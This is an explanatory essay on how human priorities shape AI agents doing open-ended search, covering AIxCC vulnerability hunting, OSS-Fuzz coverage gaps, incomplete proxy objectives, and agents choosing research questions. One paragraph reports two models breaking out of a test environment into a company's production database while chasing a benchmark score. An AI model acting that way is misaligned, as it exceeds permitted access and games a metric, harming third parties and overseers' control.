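# Whose priorities steer an AI deployed on open-ended search tasks

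## Where priorities enter a search task

An open-ended search task involves finding valuable items in a space too large to examine fully, with no fixed list of right answers. Examples include searching for security flaws in the world's open-source software, studies that bear on a medical question, or compounds that work against a disease. AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out long pieces of work with little supervision) now do a good deal of this searching. Somebody's priorities determine which part of the space an agent examines.

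Many other tasks have results that anyone can check. Multiplying the factors shows whether an agent factored a large number correctly, and running a failing test shows whether the agent made it pass. A search for security flaws has no such check for the job as a whole. The software's maintainer can confirm that a reported flaw is real, but nobody has a full list of flaws to show what the agent missed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in this field, therefore grades systems by precision, the share of delivered results that are correct.

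### Five entry points

When an agent is told to find security flaws in open-source software, the freely published code inside most commercial products, priorities enter at five points: the target list, the score, the budget, the stopping rule and the reporting filter. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is a convenient example of all five because its organisers had to write most of them down. The US defence research agency DARPA ran it with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching for flaws and repairing them without human help. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the competition's design from the organisers' documents and the teams' code.

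The target list is the set of items the search may examine. The AIxCC organisers chose software that matters to critical infrastructure and health care. They drew it from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source projects, and enrolled new projects there where necessary. The targets were also narrower than whole projects. OSS-Fuzz works by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It needs harnesses, small programs that pass those inputs to particular functions. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report on its system, explains that only flaws reachable from the supplied harnesses counted in a whole-codebase challenge. Five further challenges had no harness, and the organisers left them out of the scoring.

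Usually a person gives the agent its targets. Lbath and colleagues rate autonomy on six levels, and the agent chooses its own targets only at the highest. Even then, something gives it a reason to choose them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack anything. Both were pursuing a benchmark score, according to Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* (2026).

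A score is the rule that ranks the items on the target list and so decides which ones the agent examines first. Two AIxCC finalists ranked suspicious spots in the code by weighted votes across several tools and models, and Anthropic has its model Claude rank a project's files before a scan. The finalists' rankings served a competition in which the organisers set the points: up to 6 for a repair, up to 2 for an input that demonstrates a flaw, up to 1 for a verdict on someone else's report, and between −7 and 7 for linking these together. The points track how much developer time a submission saves or wastes. Developer time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and it does not include harm to patients.

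The scoring weights greatly affected the ranking. In the final table from Kim and colleagues, the team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 of 70 flaws, two fewer than the winner, and came sixth. Trail of Bits found 28 and came second. This was partly bad luck, since 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for repairs to a submission bug. But anyone who cared only about discovery would have ranked 42-b3yond-6ug above Trail of Bits.

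Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and chose how to divide these among the challenges. Kim and colleagues planned to use roughly 3,000 processor cores for each six-hour challenge confined to a recent code change and 1,500 for each twelve-hour challenge covering a whole codebase, or 18,000 core-hours for either kind, before adjusting for the number of harnesses. The changes with planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the largest codebase had 4.9 million, so the plan gave recent changes far more computing time per line.

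The stopping rule is the condition under which the search ends. In AIxCC it was a deadline, and points decayed to half as the deadline approached. Outside competitions the rule tends to be vaguer. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes the decision to abort a fuzzing run as mostly a judgement call. Sometimes nobody chooses the rule. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing one to nine flaws. Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of the flaws in C files with one flaw each and 39 percent in C files with nine. These models are old and the numbers are surely out of date, but a user who saw three correct reports from a nine-flaw file would have had no sign that six flaws remained.

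Priorities enter last through the reporting filter, the rule for which finds people check, pass on and act upon. AIxCC teams lost points for inaccurate submissions, so they screened their own finds first. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away valid finds. After the search, people do the filtering. Sistany argues that they make the easy repairs first, so the flaws that remain are more often in a product's basic architecture. He supports this more with argument than with measurement, and he acknowledges that memory errors in code that parses outside input are a counterexample, because they are often easy to fix and very valuable to an attacker.

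### Ranking by chance, value and cost

Suppose the target list is fixed and the agent has to choose an order. For each item, let p be the chance of finding something there, v the value of the find, and c the resources needed to look. The basic rule is to examine items in descending order of p × v / c.

Comparing two neighbours in the queue, A and B, shows why. If the agent examines A first, B waits for the time c_A. If delay reduces value in proportion to its length, the expected loss is p_B × v_B × c_A. If the agent examines B first, the expected loss is p_A × v_A × c_B. So A should go first when p_A × v_A × c_B > p_B × v_B × c_A. Dividing both sides by c_A × c_B gives p_A × v_A / c_A > p_B × v_B / c_B. If a queue breaks this order, swapping neighbours that are out of order reduces the expected loss.

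Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces the version without v to a 1957 exercise by the mathematician Richard Bellman. In it, a target sits in one of several boxes, and opening them in descending order of p divided by search time minimises the expected time to find it. If a look can miss the target, each failed look lowers a box's place in the order without ruling it out. For example, suppose two boxes are equally likely to hold the target, and a look detects it half the time when it is there. After one failed look in the first box, the probabilities are one third and two thirds, so the searcher should switch. Likewise, a scan that finds nothing in a library lowers p for that library but does not rule it out.

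The rule requires each item's cost to stay the same throughout the search. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), on robots that look for objects, uses a probability-per-cost index and calls it a greedy heuristic, partly because the cost of the next look depends on where the robot is standing. The same problem arises in software, since an agent that has already worked out how to build and run a project can read its next file with little extra work. The rule also works less well under a hard budget when items differ greatly in size. These limits matter little in the problem below, where the costs are equal.

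A cloud firm pays for a scan, and the budget covers only one of two items. Library A is widely used in cloud services, and Package B runs in hospitals.

| Item | p | v to the firm | v to the public | p × v, firm | p × v, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library A | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Hospital package B | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The agent examines A if it uses the firm's values and B if it uses the public's, although the rule and the probabilities are the same in both cases. Better information about the code would not resolve this disagreement. Even if a flaw in B were certain, the firm's product for B would rise only to 1.0, which is half its product for A. An agent could use a weighted average of the two valuations, though this requires the strong assumption that their units are comparable. It would then pick A only if the firm's values got more than about 65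 percent of the weight.

The firm's v for B is low because other people bear the harm, which economists call an externality. Sistany starts from Ross Anderson's 2001 argument that perverse incentives make systems insecure at least as much as technical weakness does.

A bigger budget does not necessarily help. Suppose each look subtracts c = 1 from the value of the search, in the same units as v. A searcher who keeps every find should stop when p × v drops below c. The firm would examine A but not B, even with an unlimited budget, because B's expected value to the firm is only 0.5. The public would want both examined. The firm and the public also disagree about B under the economist Martin Weitzman's classic rule for a searcher who may keep only the best find, which *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (2026) restates. Each item's index is the value of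 a find already in hand at which the expected improvement from looking equals c. The searcher examines items in descending order of index and stops once the best find so far beats every remaining index. B's index is 6 with the public's values and −0.5 with the firm's, and the searcher never examines an item with a negative index.

The p in the rule is also somebody's judgement. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) makes the general point that an optimal search plan maximises the chance of detection as the searcher estimates it, which need not maximise the true chance. Someone who estimates p from past finds will rate places people have already searched hard above places nobody has.

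Suppose package C certainly contains a flaw, and the firm and the public would both value finding it at 10. Its product of 10 is higher than any in the table, but the agent still opens A or B, because C is not on the target list and nobody computes its product. The agent will consider C only if somebody adds it to the list, as the AIxCC organisers did for new projects when they enrolled them in OSS-Fuzz.

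### Objectives that leave something out

A score based only on the firm's losses omits something that other people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case of an agent optimising such an incomplete objective. In their model, people value L attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. A designer gives the agent a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The agent then increases the proxy as far as possible, with no time limit.

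They first prove that if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little more of that attribute, spend the freed resources on a mentioned one, and raise the proxy further. The floor might be tolerable, but a stronger theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Roughly, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of human welfare, however low, optimisation eventually takes welfare to that level or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

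One example is a recommender system, software that picks what users see. Advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being all matter, but the proxy it optimizes includes only the first two. Total welfare rises for a while, levels off and then drops. Whichever two attributes the proxy includes, welfare eventually falls below where it started.

The theorem carries over only in part to an agent with a bounded search budget, because such an agent stops long before the limit that the theorem describes, possibly while welfare is still rising. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) obtain a related result in a different model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts with no information, unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of detail about what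 people want. They also prove that some combination of proxy and restraint exists with which the agent does better than acting with no information, but the proof doesn't establish how much restraint is right.

Searching also differs from rearranging the world because examining A does not change B. The hospital package is as safe after the scan as before it. This is similar to one of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, which is to hold the unmentioned attributes at their starting levels so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. (They also consider letting people revise the proxy at intervals or switch the agent off.) In the example, the public forgoes the difference between 4.0 and 1.2 but is otherwise no worse off.

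The simpler theorem still holds with a budget. Let the attributes be hours of scrutiny for each kind of software, with a floor of zero, and let the budget be the constraint. If the score rises with hours on cloud libraries and omits hospital software, maximizing it puts every hour into cloud libraries, by the same argument as in the proof. A small budget doesn't prevent this, because even the first hour goes there. The harm from giving hospital software no hours depends on who else is examining it. Sistany adopts an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that most code was safe mainly because the few experts who could break it had more profitable uses for their time. Cheap automated discovery removes that protection. If attackers run their own agents on hospital software, it becomes less safe while the firm's agent reads cloud libraries, so we can't assume that unexamined software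 stays as safe as it was.

### Finds and coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant space that a search examined, such as the share of all hospital packages that an agent opened. A coverage gap is a part of that space that the search did not examine, whether or not anyone knows about it. Counting finds cannot reveal a coverage gap. Suppose the firm's agent reports three flaws in package A and never opens package C. Its record of finds would be the same whether C had no flaws or fifty, so no statistic computed from that record could show which is true.

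The count can also mislead. Doubling the hours spent on A will probably produce more finds but leave the share of packages examined unchanged. Sistany describes a similar weakness in the share of identified flaws that a vendor has fixed. The vendor can improve that figure by scanning less and identifying fewer flaws, so Sistany wants it published with the scope of the scan.

Statisticians can learn something about unseen items from seen ones, within limits. Böhme borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. If a fuzzer has triggered many program behaviours only once, many more probably remain. The estimate covers only behaviours that the fuzzer could have triggered. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, face the same limit in counting animals by repeated trapping. Earlier work suggests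 that when some animals are much harder to catch than others, the catches give no reliable estimate of the total, so they estimate only the number of animals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. An estimate of this kind would leave out Package C, whose chance of being found is zero.

The AIxCC organisers could calculate recall, the share of all relevant items that a search found, because they had planted most of the flaws themselves. The winner's recall was 43 out of 70. The seven systems also found 25 previously unknown real flaws in 10 projects, but Zhang and colleagues can't give recall for those because the total number is unknown. Eight of the challenges contained no planted flaw, so a system that reported nothing there may have been right or may have missed everything. Telling the two apart takes information from outside the search, such as a close look at randomly chosen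 items from a register that includes packages like C. Tax authorities do roughly the same with random audits.

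## An AI research agent left to choose its own question

Choosing a research question is also an open-ended search task. In most demonstrations of AI systems that do research, a person names the field beforehand and picks which results to show afterwards. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) set only a broad area, let an agent choose the question, and reported every run. The agent had to write down each question it considered, so readers can see which ones it didn't choose.

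### A human and four agents

The human approves the instructions, supplies a key for the paid model service and takes no further part. A management agent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) starts the session, resumes it after usage limits and relays messages, but gives no research advice. The research agent (OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol) forms the question, does the study and writes the paper. It works on a laptop and has 12 hours to reach a draft. Another OpenAI model critiques its best candidates once. A reviewer, also Claude Opus 5.5, then re-runs the study from its records, and the research agent has two hours to respond.

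To form the question, the agent follows a written procedure. It records the first three ideas that come to mind and may give them at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. Then it lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and looks for fields outside computer science where somebody could not make a judgement until now for lack of such a technology. From these it writes at least twelve more questions and puts every question through six checks:

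- Does the study really need the technology?
- Has somebody already applied this or an existing method to the same problem?
- Does the answer simply follow from definitions or from how the data came about?
- Is there public ground truth, meaning published data that shows whether the AI's judgements are right?
- Can the agent get hold of the technology or its outputs?
- Which decision would each possible answer change?

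The agent drops any question that fails either of the last two checks, and revises or drops any that fails one of the others. It then picks the question with the highest total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The total excludes feasibility and ease of verification, but questions that would score badly on them are already less likely to pass the checks.

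### How the wording moved the candidates

Fujimura arrived at this system through 13 development runs with Japanese instructions. The table counts the candidate questions by Fujimura's classification. The "AI" category includes tools for AI agents and the practice of research.

| Run | Research model | Area in the instructions | Candidates | On AI | On societal problems | Chosen study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
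| 001 | gpt-6-sol | None | 2 | 0 | 0 | A birthday problem in probability |
| 002 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science | 2 | 0 | 0 | What to admit to a cache |
| 003 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; change someone's judgement | 10 | 4 | 3 | Tracking on Japanese local-government websites |
| 004 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science; AI-era problems welcome | 16 | 13 | 2 | Silent errors in coding agents' edit tools |
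| 005 | GPT-6 | Same | 11 | 10 | 0 | Cost of structured-output engines |
| 006 | Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with AI research agents as readers | 19 | 18 | 0 | Whether agents check welcome results less |
| 007 | Opus 5.5 | Same | 18 | 15 | 1 | Checks on benchmark values in papers |
| 008 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same | 15 | 4 | 0 | Reuse of learning-curve archives |
| 009 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, with people in the field as readers | 15 | 0 | 0 | Re-ranking in document retrieval |
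| 010 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same | 15 | 3 | 0 | Savings from workflow caches |
| 011 | gpt-6.1-sol | No field; hint at societal problems | 15 | 0 | 14 | PFAS in drinking water |
| 012 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same, starting from recent technologies | 17 | 2 | 15 | Forecasts from wastewater |
| 013 | Opus 5.5 | Same | 15 | 0 | 15 | Translating Japanese weather warnings |

The clearest change came between runs 010 and 011, which used the same model and environment. In run 010, with the field set to computer science, the agent chose to study workflow caches, which store intermediate results so a computer doesn't have to recalculate them. For run 011, Fujimura removed the field and suggested using open data to find societal problems, or proposing tools to help solve them. Of the agent's 15 candidates, 14 were about societal problems, and it chose the monitoring of PFAS, a group of persistent industrial chemicals.

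Chance is not a plausible explanation. Fujimura kept the area and the selection procedure almost the same in runs 009 and 010, and found seven pairs of matching candidates across them, although neither run had access to the other. No candidate in run 011 matched any from those two runs.

It is less clear that the one sentence caused the whole change. The same revision named new readers and told the agent not to take topics from its own resource limits. The instruction about resource limits probably mattered, because the storage cap in run 010 had affected the agent's candidates, and 7 of the 15 were about compression, storage, caching or deduplication. Fujimura also never removed the field without adding the hint, so run 011 shows only what happens when one area replaces another. The only run with no area was run 001, which had no selection procedure either. In that run, the agent thought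 of two questions and finished the study in about 12 minutes.

The choice of model also affected the topics. When the intended readers were AI agents, 15 of Claude Opus 5.5's 18 candidates in run 007 were about AI or research practice, compared with 4 of gpt-6.1-sol's 15 in run 008. In run 013, 14 of Opus's 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, while none of gpt-6.1-sol's candidates did in any of its runs.

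Fujimura never picked a question but went through twelve versions of the instructions while able to see the results of earlier runs. This gave human priorities another way to influence the agent's choice.

### Nine fields and one kind of satellite data

For the evaluation, Fujimura translated the instructions into English, ran a pilot, froze the system and ran it four more times. The agent wrote 77 candidates over the five runs, all on society or the environment. They fell into nine fields, from the environment (17) and disasters and water (14) to energy (4) and cultural heritage (3).

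The chosen studies were much more alike. They concerned changes in US tree cover, the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold at the same time, Swiss crop diversity, mapping small wetlands, and matching wetlands with similar water regimes. All but the temperature study used annual satellite embeddings, in which a model summarises a year of observations of each patch of ground as a list of numbers.

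The procedure explains much of this. Satellite embeddings are recent, anyone can download them, and governments publish maps to check them against. Few other technologies meet all these conditions. In the last run, the candidate question with the second-highest score was whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped that question because it could not get the software's model weights or outputs, a reason unrelated to how much the answer matters.

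The model may be partly responsible, as Fujimura acknowledges, since gpt-6.1-sol did the research in all five runs. A little evidence suggests that the procedure mattered more. Runs 012 and 013 had a looser rule about which technologies count as new, and neither led to a satellite study. But those runs also had Japanese instructions, so the looser rule may not explain the difference. Running the frozen instructions with a different model, and then again without the ground-truth check, would separate the model's influence from the procedure's.

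The critic raised between 21 and 26 points per run and changed how the agent measured things, but it never changed which question the agent picked. This was partly because the instructions forbade the agent to base a decision on the critic's rankings or new topics.

Five runs are a small sample, and one of them, the pilot, was not in the registered plan, which covered runs 015 to 019. After seeing the results of three of those runs, Fujimura amended the plan to include the pilot and drop run 019, and discloses this as a deviation. The change makes little difference to the narrowing, since three of the four studies other than the pilot used satellite embeddings.

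The papers were modest. Two outside AI reviewers gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly have guessed the main answer from how the agent set up the study. Two of the five main results were negative or null. In one of these, the agent wrote in its draft that satellite data helped to match wetlands, until the reviewer pointed out that scrambled data had changed the results just as much. A developer who showed only the best paper would probably have left that one out.

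### Problems that come with data

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that this kind of narrowing happens across the natural sciences. They call it the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and come to treat the rest as unimportant. AI methods need numerical signals and usually a lot of tidy data, so projects that use them move toward problems that offer both. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers that linked AI adoption to a smaller range of topics.

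The running example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, which carry ions between a battery's electrodes. A generative model can propose materials to fit whatever property somebody specifies. If that person specifies ionic conductivity rather than ease of manufacture or recycling, the model's proposals will reflect that priority.

Fujimura's runs mostly fit this argument. The procedure starts with recent technologies and looks for uses, which Bisht and colleagues call technology-push. The agent ended up where labelled data was plentiful. However, requiring ground truth has a benefit, because without labels for the wetlands the reviewer could not have compared the scrambled data with the real data. Bisht and colleagues want people to choose where to apply AI according to scientific need, but they also want to use simulations as verifiers during training, which would favour questions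 that somebody can simulate.

They also report that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural-science domains. So replacing gpt-6.1-sol might not make the questions much more varied, though in the development runs switching models did at least change the country and the subject.

Even an agent with an assigned question decides a lot for itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days, $3,000 in model credit and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions close to those of the papers' authors but gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. They stopped with more than half the credit unspent, and the authors rejected both results.

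### One researcher's taste as an oracle

The agent can also consult somebody's judgement as it works. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs and runs experiments on steering a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. An earlier version had drifted into making small refinements to whatever scored best. In the new version, the agents write down a prediction before each experiment and cannot change it afterwards. They also ask an oracle called kkanbu what to read, what to try and what to investigate next.

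The oracle stores one researcher's taste as a graph of 54 linked statements. The researcher entered 12 of them directly, as convictions. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model searched the graph for gaps and generated questions about them, and the researcher approved or edited each answer. One of the statements is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". When an agent submits a question, the software finds statements with matching keywords, follows their links for two steps and uses a language model to write an answer in the researcher's voice.

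Zhang and colleagues ran the system on the same eleven research streams with the oracle (45 experiments) and without it (34 experiments). Both arms used the same scoring rule, a success rate out of 100 that gives extra weight to dense obstacles. The two arms scored about the same, and in each the system falsified roughly three quarters of its own hypotheses. The highest-scoring trained policy, at 90.96, came from the arm without the oracle. The highest score overall, 92.43, came from the oracle arm with an added filter that adjusts a finished policy's speed commands to avoid collisions. That score is somewhat inflated, because the filter's setting was the best of five on the same obstacle densities used to calculate the score.

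The arms differed more in where they looked for improvements. The researcher's profile lists four places to look: the data, the model's built-in assumptions, the training objective and test-time adjustments. The oracle arm tried all four, including five experiments on test-time adjustments, while the other arm ran none of that kind. This count is weak evidence by itself. If the five were randomly distributed among all 79 experiments, they would all land in the oracle arm about 5 percent of the time, and experiments within a stream are not independent. The planning transcripts are better evidence because they show that the oracle proposed the filter.

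The oracle also carried lessons between streams. Without it, seven streams separately worked out that the training demonstrations were at fault before one of them acted on this and produced the 90.96 policy. But the oracle's hypotheses were right no more often, and some of its larger bets were the experiment's failures that used the most resources.

A different researcher operated each arm, so some of the differences between them may come from the operators. The scoring rule and the record forms in both arms already reflected the researcher's taste, which would make the oracle's effect look smaller. According to the main text, the second arm had no record of the researcher's taste, but an appendix mentions a static digest from the same profile. If the agents used that digest, the experiment compared a live oracle with a fixed summary.

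### Who steered the enzyme search

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene is next to a long array of DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

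In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as their test case. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic says the agents used their own judgement about which candidates looked interesting.

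People took a larger part after the search. According to the technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the search ran "without human intervention", but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely" by Claude.

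Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had not published this. But it had been sharing its research with Claude, according to a photo caption in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the story. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

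In October Mestre told CNN that the two teams had "essentially the same finding". Recul reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, saying they had taken a broad direction and then judged for themselves what mattered in the data.

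These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In this search, Claude may well have noticed the repeats itself, even though scientists had told it which enzymes to examine. How much the scientists' prompt narrowed the search further depends on its wording, and Fujimura's runs suggest that a sentence or two can matter a great deal. The full prompt and the agents' transcripts could show how much it did, but not what Claude had learned in training. Checking whether the two finds are the same would require comparing Anthropic's results with Mestre's unpublished drafts.

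## Code that OSS-Fuzz never runs

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, publishes daily reports showing which lines of each project's code its tests ran, so outsiders can see much of what the search misses. Even so, serious flaws have survived for years in projects that the service tests every day.

### How a fuzzer explores a program

Most modern fuzzers work like this:

1. Somebody supplies a starting set of inputs, such as a few small image files.
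2. The fuzzer picks one and alters it slightly, for instance by changing some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the altered input and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and later alters it further.
5. If the program crashes, or a detector built into it notices a memory error, the fuzzer saves the input that caused this. Then it returns to step 2.

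Steps 3 and 4, known as coverage feedback, let the fuzzer get past a program's checks one at a time. Suppose an image parser checks a file's type, then its version, then its dimensions. An input that passes the first check runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it to try to pass the second. Without the feedback, the fuzzer would have to pass all three at once by luck.

The fuzzer only produces a string of bytes. The harness turns those bytes into whatever a particular function expects and then calls that function. For example, a harness for a function that decodes text into binary data has to create an output buffer, pass in the fuzzer's bytes as the text, and choose a character set. If the project has no other harness, the fuzzer can run only that function and the code it calls, however long fuzzing continues.

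### Who decides what the service runs

Google's team decides which projects get in. According to Google's *Accepting New Projects*, a project must have a significant user base or be critical to global IT infrastructure. The team judges each request individually, and Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* list two considerations: exposure to remote attacks, and how many users and other projects depend on the software. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* give a criticality score of at least 0.7 as an example of what qualifies. (The score is an automated rating of a project's importance from 0 to 1.)

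Someone also has to apply and name a contact who is an established contributor to the project and has a Google account. A package that nobody maintains any more may have no contributor willing to be the contact, and one that runs in a few hundred hospitals might have too few users to qualify. OSS-Fuzz's list of projects matters beyond fuzzing because Anthropic and the AIxCC organisers have both drawn on it for AI scans.

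Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Programming Language Matter?* that once a project is in OSS-Fuzz, its developers have to write their own harnesses. Outside contributors sometimes write them instead. Whoever writes a harness decides which functions the fuzzer can reach. Google pays up to $5,000 for a project's first integration and up to $1,000 for each 10 percent gain in line coverage, the share of the project's lines that ran at least once. Still, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* that only around a third of projects got past 50 percent coverage.

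### GStreamer, Poppler and Exiv2

GitHub Security Lab looks for flaws in open-source software. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, by one of its researchers, describes three projects in which serious flaws went undetected through years of fuzzing.

GStreamer handles audio and video on the GNOME desktop. Ubuntu runs it when a user plays a media file in the default player, and also when a user opens a folder, to make thumbnails. In December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed GStreamer for seven years, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had two active fuzzing harnesses, which ran about 19 percent of its code. The encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93 percent line coverage. High coverage is easier to reach in bzip2 because it is a far smaller program, but two harnesses are clearly too few for a framework that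 reads so many media formats.

OSS-Fuzz probably never runs the other 81 percent of GStreamer because it was no one's job to write more than the two existing harnesses, not because anyone decided that code was unimportant. GitHub's researcher thinks that many developers enrol their projects as a formality and then assume that Google is protecting them. In some projects the fuzzing build fails, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them at all.

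Poppler, which reads PDF files on Ubuntu, looked much better, with 16 fuzzers and line coverage of about 60 percent. But Kevin Backhouse, a colleague of the researcher, published an attack on Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, in which the victim only has to open a malicious file. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, a library for a scanned-document format that was popular around 2000. Evince and its successor, Papers, ship with DjVuLibre by default, so it was on millions of machines, but the OSS-Fuzz build did not include it. An attacker can use any format the viewer opens, but OSS-Fuzz organises its work by project, and the people who set up Poppler's fuzzing had no particular reason to include a library for a different format.

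Poppler's fuzzing also has a less obvious gap in the libraries Poppler uses to draw fonts and images. Their low coverage suggests that nobody had set them up to record which code ran. The fuzzer can still run that code through Poppler, but without feedback it can't detect when an input reaches something new there, so it tends to miss the deeper parts.

Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files, and is used by programs such as GIMP and LibreOffice. Backhouse helped enrol it in OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and the fuzzing found several vulnerabilities, but other researchers were still finding new ones more than three years later. GitHub's researcher says this is because people who fuzz media software tend to concentrate on decoding, since attackers can obviously send someone a malicious file, and pay less attention to encoding. This judgement about value, the v in the ranking rule, is reasonable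 for someone viewing photos at home. It works less well for a cloud service that automatically converts strangers' images, because the service runs the encoding code on whatever they upload.

OSS-Fuzz's public statistics showed that it had never run most of GStreamer's code. They could not have shown the DjVuLibre gap in the same way, because a library left out of the build has no coverage figure.

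### Flaws in code that has run

A fuzzer can run a line of code many times and still miss a bug in it. GitHub's researcher gives the example of a small web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number supplied by the client. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without finding anything, but the server crashes if the client sends 4,312. If the fuzzer picked 32-bit numbers at random, it would have about one chance in four billion of hitting that number on each try. The fuzzer's coverage feedback doesn't help, because 4,311 runs the same code as 7.

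The order in which code runs can matter too. Common fuzzers record edges, the transitions from one block of code to the next, but not longer sequences. If a program passes data through several plugins that change shared variables, running the plugins in a different order may put the program in a new state without producing a new edge. Some fuzzers can also record the preceding few blocks or the chain of function calls. Others can track variables' values, but tracking every variable would create too many cases, so GitHub's researcher tracks only "strategic" ones and admits that choosing them depends on experience.

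Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and the time spent running it. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, caps inputs at 1 megabyte by default, but one flaw in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes. Time limits are typically 1 to 10 milliseconds per input. Backhouse found a flaw in Poppler that takes 12 hours to trigger, which makes it impractical for attackers too. Many other flaws take only a few seconds to trigger, but that is still too long for most fuzzers. The limits exist because a fuzzer that spends ten seconds on one input could have tested thousands of others in that time.

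### Estimating what the fuzzer has yet to see

When a fuzzer has run for a week and found nothing, someone has to decide whether to stop it. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer can be used to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

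Böhme's alternative is to use the ecologists' methods. Each input counts as an animal caught in the forest, and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, is its species. The residual risk is the chance that the next input will trigger something new. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of inputs tried and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once.

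This works because any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would then have shown something new only if no other input triggered the same behaviour. There are f₁ inputs like that, so their share, f₁ / n, is a natural guess for the chance that the next input will show something new.

For example, if a fuzzer tries 1,000,000 inputs and 20 behaviours occur exactly once, U is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. If none of the inputs exposed an error, U is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input will, since an error would be one kind of new behaviour.

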